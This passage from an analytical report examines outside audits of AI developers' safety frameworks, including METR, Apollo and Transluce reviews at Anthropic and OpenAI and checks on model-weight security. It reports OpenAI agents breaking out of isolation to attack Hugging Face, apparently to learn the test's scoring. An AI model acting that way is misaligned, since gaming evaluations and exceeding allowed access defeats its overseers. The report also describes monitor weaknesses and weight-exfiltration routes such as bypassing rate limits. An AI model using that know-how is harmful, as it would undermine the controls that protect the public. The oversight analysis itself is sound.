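Cost is probably the weakest objection for the largest developers, which can easily afford $1 million. Their engineers' and managers' time is scarcer. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and doing an internal review first to find and fix obvious problems cheaply. They accept that some costs don't shrink with the size of the review, which could make it too expensive for smaller companies. Some advocates of audits have a stake in them, since several of Brundage's co-authors work at organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that could be hired to do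 them.

Leaks are a more serious worry. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That total includes third parties of every kind, so it is weak evidence about reviewers in particular. The paper recommends vetting reviewers like new employees, logging every file they open, splitting sensitive material between them, and keeping the most secret documents in a supervised room. These precautions reduce the risk but do not remove it. A review may also expose weaknesses that thieves could have used, and Homewood and colleagues think this benefit could outweigh the added risk.

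A favourable report may also reassure people more than it should. Reviewers have a reason to be lenient because they want to keep their clients. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations, a flagship project of the AI safety community, ended up helping the AI companies. It criticises the testing of models, but a compliance certificate could be even better publicity, because customers may take it to mean that the product is safe. Brundage and colleagues count an advantage in winning contracts among the benefits of audits, as it would reward careful developers, but this works only if careless developers fail. As safeguards, they propose stating the level of assurance in every report and withdrawing a finding when its assumptions no longer hold.

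Box-ticking is harder to prevent, and the two proposals for doing so partly conflict. Homewood and colleagues want companies to replace vague promises with specific ones stating what will happen and when. They also want reviewers to list any promises that remain too vague to check. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies will work towards whatever auditors measure, and that fixed standards will fall behind the technology. They would keep the goals of an audit constant, let auditors choose and change the methods, and create an oversight body that inspects auditors and can revoke their credentials. Specific promises are still worth having, provided that reviewers can also investigate problems the promises don't cover.

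Too few people are qualified to do this work, and many of those who are hold shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with direct equity in the audited company from leading the audit, but let recent employees take on narrow technical tasks. They also want to accredit auditors, train academic researchers to join audit teams, and protect auditors who act in good faith from lawsuits. These measures would take time and would not increase the number of clients. In other fields, auditors' independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of their fees. A specialist firm whose only clients were four AI developers paying equal fees would get 25% from each.

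## What outside reviewers have been allowed to see

Several outside groups have worked inside AI developers or read their unpublished documents. Much of the published work comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. These reviews mostly assessed how dangerous the models were, and seldom whether a company had kept its promises. But their terms show what a compliance reviewer could expect: how many people a company will admit, for how long, what it will show them, and how much of their report it will want to cut.

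### Reading the companies' own reports

In the summer of 2025 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", though METR had only OpenAI's word that the answers were true. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

That October, METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Having both versions lets a reviewer judge whether the redacted passages would change a reader's mind.

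Anthropic's framework now provides for outside experts to comment on its risk reports, separately from the yearly review of procedure.

METR's review of the February 2026 risk report shows what such experts can find. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) judged that this evidence did not support the conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research showing that answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer, more than 6% of the sample, as a no.

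METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because neither its own tests nor the model's public use since release had produced any sign that the model could automate a key field of research. It would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text, so it published one review of the original and another of the anticipated version, and recommended that readers use the first. A compliance reviewer who checked only whether Anthropic had published the report on time and with the right approvals might well have found nothing wrong.

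METR used a broader format for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several developers at once. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers), and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public version, but the companies controlled which non-public facts about them could appear in it. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is releasing a model, which suits frameworks with duties that begin during internal use.

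### Working on site

METR has also tested the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. According to a list of METR's publications, one staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's monitoring and security and found several new ones. METR published this work in March 2026.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the laptops they used never left the building. They too found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified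 the fixes.

METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. They had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and not to disclose the redactions independently. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything important. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in under much more public pressure. On 11–13 July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation on a cybersecurity test broke into the platform's systems. METR's 26 August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration ...*, described about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how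 the test's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers.

METR's staff spent about six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They had little choice, since one person reading for ten hours a day would have had about three seconds for each message or file. The counts are probably the most reliable findings, because software can count messages accurately. The conclusion about motive is weaker because it depends on how well METR's agents interpreted what OpenAI's agents had written, and on how many of those interpretations a person checked.

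The report covered the agents' behaviour. This is useful evidence about whether OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold, but much less useful for establishing when managers learned of the danger or whether they halted development as the framework required. OpenAI and Redwood also published reports that day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later fired three of its safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's report.

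### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the first without waiting for its competitors. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Boise State Public Radio quotes his vow as "employee-like access" to internal company systems. Google DeepMind and xAI also supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

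On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

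Companies also describe their commitments to outside review differently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories have pledged to work with external "auditors or evaluators". OpenAI describes its own commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro. An auditor gives an opinion on whether conduct meets stated criteria, while an evaluator may only test models. Under Anthropic's wording, a company could keep the pledge by hiring only evaluators, without having anyone check whether it followed its framework.

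The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers let reviewers interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day.

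### METR at Anthropic

Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious people or competitors, so evaluators should see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

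Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It may require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, which UA.News lists as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Reuters describes the same three categories as off limits to METR, which would prevent METR from assessing that material at all, whereas with a redaction it can read a passage and report that it had to cut it. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the contents.

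Not every evaluator gets these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and evaluators may challenge the redactions publicly |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is so far the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after that. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. This work is much closer to what Anthropic's own testing teams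 do than to an audit of the company's conduct.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners and decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, another security company, called the arrangement "the best news I've seen all week".

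Krell is right if the task is to oversee the whole company, but checking a framework's procedures is a smaller job. A review of 200 person-days, which would cost about $1 million, would occupy six people for less than seven weeks. METR's team also has models to evaluate, though, and it can't do both at once.

The fullest example of what METR can find at Anthropic is a separate project that began earlier, a study from 12 August to 29 October 2026 of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR saw data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the study and held around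 fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 140 working days on essentially one question. METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time its models reach it, the company plans to have made them much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI.) In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the threshold.

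METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

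METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion document published the same day, 5 November, addressed the August risk report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR could reach this view because it had both the public and private versions of the risk report. The public version described a large speed-up from AI that still fell short of a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave the company's central estimate as just under a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.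 The public description was consistent with the central estimate but hid how close the judgement was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. METR measured progress against March 2024 to October 2025, and acknowledged that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework used the pace of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, so the same pace could be a doubling by one baseline but not the other. Anthropic has since revised the threshold twice. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside the framework and thought that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed, according to Zvi's *AI R&D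 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and former Responsible Scaling Officer, promised an analysis of where the company stands against its framework "in the coming weeks".

Outsiders can't check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap". That reason is sensible, since a faster race would increase the risk METR was studying, but it also suits Anthropic commercially, as McCandlish acknowledged.

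METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so the public knows which conclusions require trusting METR's judgement. The summary from OpenAI's monitoring exercise did not give readers this information.

### OpenAI's November pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad described the access as "deep" and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. Each organisation has a separate question to investigate.

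**Apollo Research** is to send six people to OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims about whether OpenAI's models work covertly against their developers: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

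Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a team had started using a model before a required safeguard was ready. If Apollo found no record of this and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could not publish the engineer's account, though it could disclose that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects the company from rumours and faulty memories, but it would seriously hinder a compliance review, because people who skip a procedure often leave no record and interviews may be the only evidence.

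Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Its staff will work on site with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see records of earlier training and test runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are its written arguments that a model is safe. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions in unusual detail. OpenAI pays only for computing and facilities, approves each staff member in advance, and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

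OpenAI may request redactions from Transluce's report, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, which the public knows least about. The board's Safety and Security Committee will get the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. Transluce warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It will sample checkpoints, training records and monitoring records, and can set its own priorities within the agreed scope. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. METR also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example. A second assessment, of monitoring, depends on agreement about its scope.

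Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will use its methods to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Zvi thinks this looks like contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

The pilots drew criticism mainly because of Altman's earlier promise. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI had fired, wrote that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised much more. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale objected to the narrow scopes and the limits on contact with staff, who "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments. Zvi and Nathan Calvin of Encode both criticized the terms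 but welcomed the pilots as a first step. Zvi pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to run them.

The main on-site arrangements compare as follows:

| Review | Question | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Does the monitoring of agents work? | One researcher each, three weeks | Internal code, documents, some staff | Broad summary; redactions not disclosable |
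| METR on Hugging Face | Why did the agents attack, and how did they cooperate? | About six days on site | Records of the agents' behaviour | Public report |
| METR on research speed at Anthropic | How much is AI speeding up research? | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | Internal data, private risk report, about 15 interviews | Most key evidence redacted; METR could disclose this |
| METR embedded at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Six people, ongoing | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
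| Apollo at OpenAI | Do models covertly work against developers? | Six people, four months | Selected models, data and approved staff | Two reports; attestation for what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Are the alignment tests good enough? | Six weeks | A few models, selected tests, safety case documents | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Did the largest training run produce misaligned behaviour? | Pilot | Samples from that run | Report to come |
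| Goodfire at OpenAI | What is happening inside models during training? | Pilot | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Neither METR nor Transluce takes money from the developers it assesses, which removes the most obvious reason for leniency. Each still depends on those developers for computing resources and future invitations. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess, but both Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. An evaluator that published a harsh report might be given a narrower scope next time, and outsiders would have trouble proving why.

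### Whether anyone is checking compliance

Zvi claims that none of OpenAI's four pilots will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's primary job. The published scopes largely support his claim. Apollo, METR and Goodfire will study models and training. Their findings could show that OpenAI's safeguards are weak, which could be relevant to compliance because the framework requires safeguards against misalignment for some internal use. But none of the three has been asked to find out whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed those safeguards or who approved the model.

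Transluce comes closest to verifying compliance. It will see OpenAI's tests and safety case documents, so it might notice if OpenAI's published account of a released model did not match the internal results. A serious mismatch would be evidence that OpenAI had breached its safety framework. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would receive information on how test results inform release decisions. That would be the first part of the programme to look at decisions, though the details are not final.

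Anthropic's arrangement has more room for this kind of check, because METR can publish findings on the company's practices and has access to the systems that would hold the evidence. METR has not yet published a review of whether Anthropic followed its framework requirement by requirement. So far it has tested the company's reasoning, caught a miscounted survey answer, and questioned the company's conclusion that it had not reached a threshold. That last question matters for compliance because reaching the threshold triggers duties. If the models had crossed it in July, a reviewer would next have to ask which duties applied from that date and whether Anthropic had met them. METR's two November reports address only whether the threshold was crossed.

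In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, worries that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because the science of how humans might lose control of AI is so young. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims that a third party could prove false. She would rather see the evidence made public so that standards can develop.

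Her argument is strong against certificates that a model is safe, and METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic's acceleration illustrates the problem. Her argument is weaker against checks on procedure. Without a theory of misalignment, a reviewer can still check whether staff tested a model by the deadline, whether executives read the objections before they approved a risk report, and whether the public version left out a doubt that the private one contained.

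## Checking claims about the security of model weights

Security is one of the hardest parts of a safety framework for outsiders to check, because reviewers can't publish a way to steal a model, as they could publish proof of a missed deadline, without also showing it to thieves. Yet a security failure could undo most of the other protections, since anyone who copies the model weights can run the model cheaply without the developer's filters or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, but puts the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

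Developers usually describe their defences in general terms. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) counts more than 100 new controls but explains only a few in any detail. To confirm that the controls work, an outsider would need to know the exceptions to each one, the levels at which alarms go off, and the weaknesses that testers found, which is the same information a thief would want. RAND accepts that AI companies can't responsibly share everything about their security, but warns that if each company decides alone, one team's odd view could affect people far beyond that team.

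The absence of any known theft is weak evidence that a developer's weights are secure. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, and most of the advanced hacking groups that RAND discusses operate for years before anyone discovers them.

### Five levels of attacker

Nobody can check a claim that weights are "secure" until the developer specifies the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and in government, and identified 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. It then defined five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

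| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; hackers who try everyone and target no one |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Individual professional hackers; strong groups making little effort |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
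| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level hackers | Intelligence agencies that can run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Agencies with expertise years ahead of public knowledge |

RAND also lists minimum measures for each level. At SL3, for example, the developer hires an elite outside team to attack the system, gives the team access to the design and code, and has it test what a disloyal employee could do. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the location where the weights are stored.

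RAND offers these lists as a starting point for security teams, not as a complete standard or compliance regime, and acknowledges that experts may disagree about whether a real system meets a level. Experts agreed much more about what criminals can do than about what states can do, so a claim to have reached SL4 would be harder to judge than a claim to have reached SL2. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write requirements for AI data centres at the highest level.

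### The standard Anthropic activated in May 2025

According to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025 and applied them to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them, but its policy required them because the company could not rule out that it did.

The security part of ASL-3 requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In version 2.2 of its framework, these attackers include criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that attack widely without singling out a target. Anthropic excludes state programmes that target it specifically, as well as about ten other groups with similar resources.

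Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before the announcement, and narrowed the standard, as the changelog in version 3.4 confirms. Previously Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". From 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working under the influence of a state.

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" by access rather than skill, as someone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore covers a salesperson who tries to break into those systems, but not an engineer who already works on them.

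Anthropic's reasons differ for the two capability thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For biological weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not affect the risk much. For automated research, the main danger was that AI systems would sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require stealing weights.

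The argument about sabotage is reasonable, but the one about biological weapons is weaker, because a single employee could give everyone a copy without safeguards by putting the weights online. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and RAND's SL3 covers them. Anthropic's ASL-3 is less demanding on this point, despite the similar name.

Given the timing, Anthropic may have changed the standard because it could not meet the old one, but the public record isn't enough to tell. The Safeguards Report presents Anthropic's argument that it meets the standard, and a reviewer with internal access could check how any drafts written before 14 May dealt with insiders. The amendment itself did not breach the policy, which allowed changes that the board approved and the company logged.

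Some of Anthropic's controls do protect against insiders. An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. But if an engineer with access found a way to copy the model without anyone's help, a reviewer applying version 2.2 could still conclude that Anthropic met its standard.

### What each kind of check proves

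Several kinds of check are available, and most of them test something narrower than the claim that a developer makes.

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The company's chosen controls worked over a period | Whether those controls would stop a particular attacker |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The company has an organised way of finding and managing security risks | The strength of individual defences; anything outside the certificate's scope |
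| Penetration test | Whether skilled testers could break into the systems they tried | Other systems; attackers with more time |
| Adversarial exercise by an outside team | Whether staff notice and stop a realistic theft | Better attackers; later changes to the system |
| Review of access logs | Who opened the weights, and whether they had approval | Access that nobody logged |
| Hardware attestation | Whether a particular machine started with approved software | Flaws in that software; copies on other machines |
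| Government testing | How the defences cope with methods that only states know | Most of the result, if the government keeps it secret |

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it already had a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate, and certifications for cloud security and AI management. For a Type 2 report, an accounting firm examines evidence of how controls worked over several months, which is more than most outsiders have done for the rest of a safety framework. But the company being audited largely designs those controls itself.

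A security certificate may not support a claim to resist particular attackers. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic gives SOC 2 compliance as an example of outside validation for ASL-2, the lower standard, which only requires stopping most opportunistic attackers. A company could have a SOC 2 report and meet only ASL-2, so the report can't show that it has reached ASL-3.

Auditors also can't test how a new control operates until it has been in use long enough to produce records, which might take six months. Outside auditors had reviewed the initial design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and made suggestions that the company considered important. Their review is evidence about the controls' design, not their operation, and the company acknowledged that it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses to our controls". It also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related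 roles, just above the minimum of roughly 5% that it expected to need. A reviewer could quickly check that figure against staff records, but it is poor evidence that the weights are safe.

An outside team that tries to steal the weights comes closer to testing the claim itself, but one failed attempt proves little. If a criminal group would succeed in 30% of its attempts, an equally skilled team would fail 70% of the time, and the company would pass the test. It would take nine independent failed attempts to give 95% confidence that the success rate was below 30%, since 0.7^9 is about 0.04, and few companies will pay for nine. Real attackers can also keep trying. If each independent attempt had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 would succeed is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

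The result of a red-team test also depends on the team's instructions. A team that spends two weeks attacking a public website learns little about how well the weights are protected. For SL3, RAND calls for red-teaming with substantial funding and attempts that start with an employee's access. Reviewers should ask which methods the company prohibited and whether its security staff knew the dates in advance.

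A reviewer can compare access approvals with the storage system's logs of who opened the files. An intruder with administrator rights might alter both. RAND's measures for SL4 include protecting the logs in hardware, which would make this harder.

In hardware attestation, a chip in the server computes a hash of the software when the machine starts, signs the hash with a secret key, and sends it to the reviewer, who compares it with the hash of the approved version. The signed hash would be of little use to a thief, so a developer could perhaps publish it. But attestation can't reveal a second copy of the weights on a machine outside the scheme.

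Government testers may know methods that private testers don't. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew about had never become public. An intelligence agency is therefore probably best able to judge whether a developer has reached SL4 or SL5. But it would probably classify its findings, and customers in other countries might worry that the agency could steal the weights itself.

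### How long a theft would take

One of Anthropic's controls takes advantage of the size of the weights. Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold them, so that a theft would take long enough for somebody to notice. It described these limits in 2025 as preliminary and did not publish the numbers, so the following figures are only illustrative. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the limit is 10 megabytes per second, copying it takes

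2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 10,000,000 bytes per second = 200,000 seconds ≈ 56 hours

The limit protects the model only if this is longer than the time staff need to notice the theft and stop it. A theft that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would be over before 2 a.m. on Monday. For the 56 hours to mean anything, a reviewer would also have to confirm that:

- **The thief needs all 2 terabytes.** Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the size to a quarter, often with little loss of ability. Copying would then take 14 hours.
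- **The limit applies to all connections together.** If ten connections each had their own limit of 10 megabytes per second, a thief using all ten would need less than 6 hours.
- **The limit covers every way out.** A backup route with an exemption that carries 1 gigabyte per second would let the whole model out in 33 minutes. Two terabytes also fit on a portable drive.
- **There are no copies elsewhere.** The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, said that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights, but expected this to become rarer. A reviewer should also check the developer's cloud partners.
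- **An intruder can't change the limit.** An administrator may be able to raise a limit set in software.
- **Somebody adds up small transfers.** At 0.1 megabytes per second, copying the model would take 231 days, and an alarm that reacts only to sudden bursts might never go off.
- **Staff act on alarms at any hour.** The reviewer should look at what happened after earlier alarms, including false ones.

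A drill can test several of these points at once. With permission from a few executives, the reviewer tries to send out 2 terabytes of random data and times the response. If staff cut the connection after 20 hours, the reviewer would have 720 gigabytes, or 36% of the file. The reviewer could then publish whether staff stopped the simulated theft, without revealing the limit.

Protecting the weights does not stop a developer's techniques from leaking. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways they could leak and proposes a separate set of five levels for protecting them. A traffic limit would do little to prevent such leaks, because an employee can pass on some techniques in a short conversation.

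### Promises of outside checks and confidential reports

Stelling and colleagues argue that frameworks should specify in advance the measures against theft and provide for ongoing checks that they work. But the twelve frameworks they studied often had commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

Anthropic's version 2.2 was more specific. Besides the sampling audit and the attacks by outside experts, Anthropic expected independent validation of its threat assessment, but it promised only to develop plans for audits and for sharing the findings with management. Version 3.4 does not list these audits. The ASL-3 protections it describes include "a number of noteworthy security controls", and Anthropic warns that the specifics may change. A reviewer would have to decide whether outside audits are among the protections that Anthropic must maintain. Anthropic includes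 security at about RAND's SL4 only in its recommendations to the industry, so it can fall short of that level without breaking its policy.

In 2026, METR tested monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the weaknesses it found are only indirect evidence about whether a person could steal the model weights.

Confidential reports are one way around the secrecy problem. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would cover theft. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or use AI to analyse records that the company would not hand over. Companies already share such secrets with penetration testers and potential buyers.

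Anthropic's framework might allow outside experts to check its claims about the security of model weights. Each risk report must describe the company's security measures and discuss how effective they are. Anthropic may withhold passages from outside reviewers only for legal reasons, not merely because the material is sensitive or might leak. But a review is compulsory only if the Trust requests one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. The framework also requires reviewers to be experts in testing models for dangerous abilities, so a specialist in data-centre security might not qualify. Even qualified reviewers would be assessing Anthropic's description of its defences, which cannot replace an attempt to breach them.

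A confidential report lets a board or a regulator act on bad news, but the public has to trust the recipients to do so. Auditors could make the recipients easier to trust by publishing facts of little use to a thief: which attackers they considered, who did the testing and when, whether a simulated theft succeeded, and how many serious weaknesses the company took more than 90 days to fix. They should publish the number of weaknesses only after the company has fixed them.

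## What employees and former employees can show

Employees know about things that a reviewer cannot find in a company's records, such as objections left out of meeting minutes and exemptions that a manager granted in conversation.

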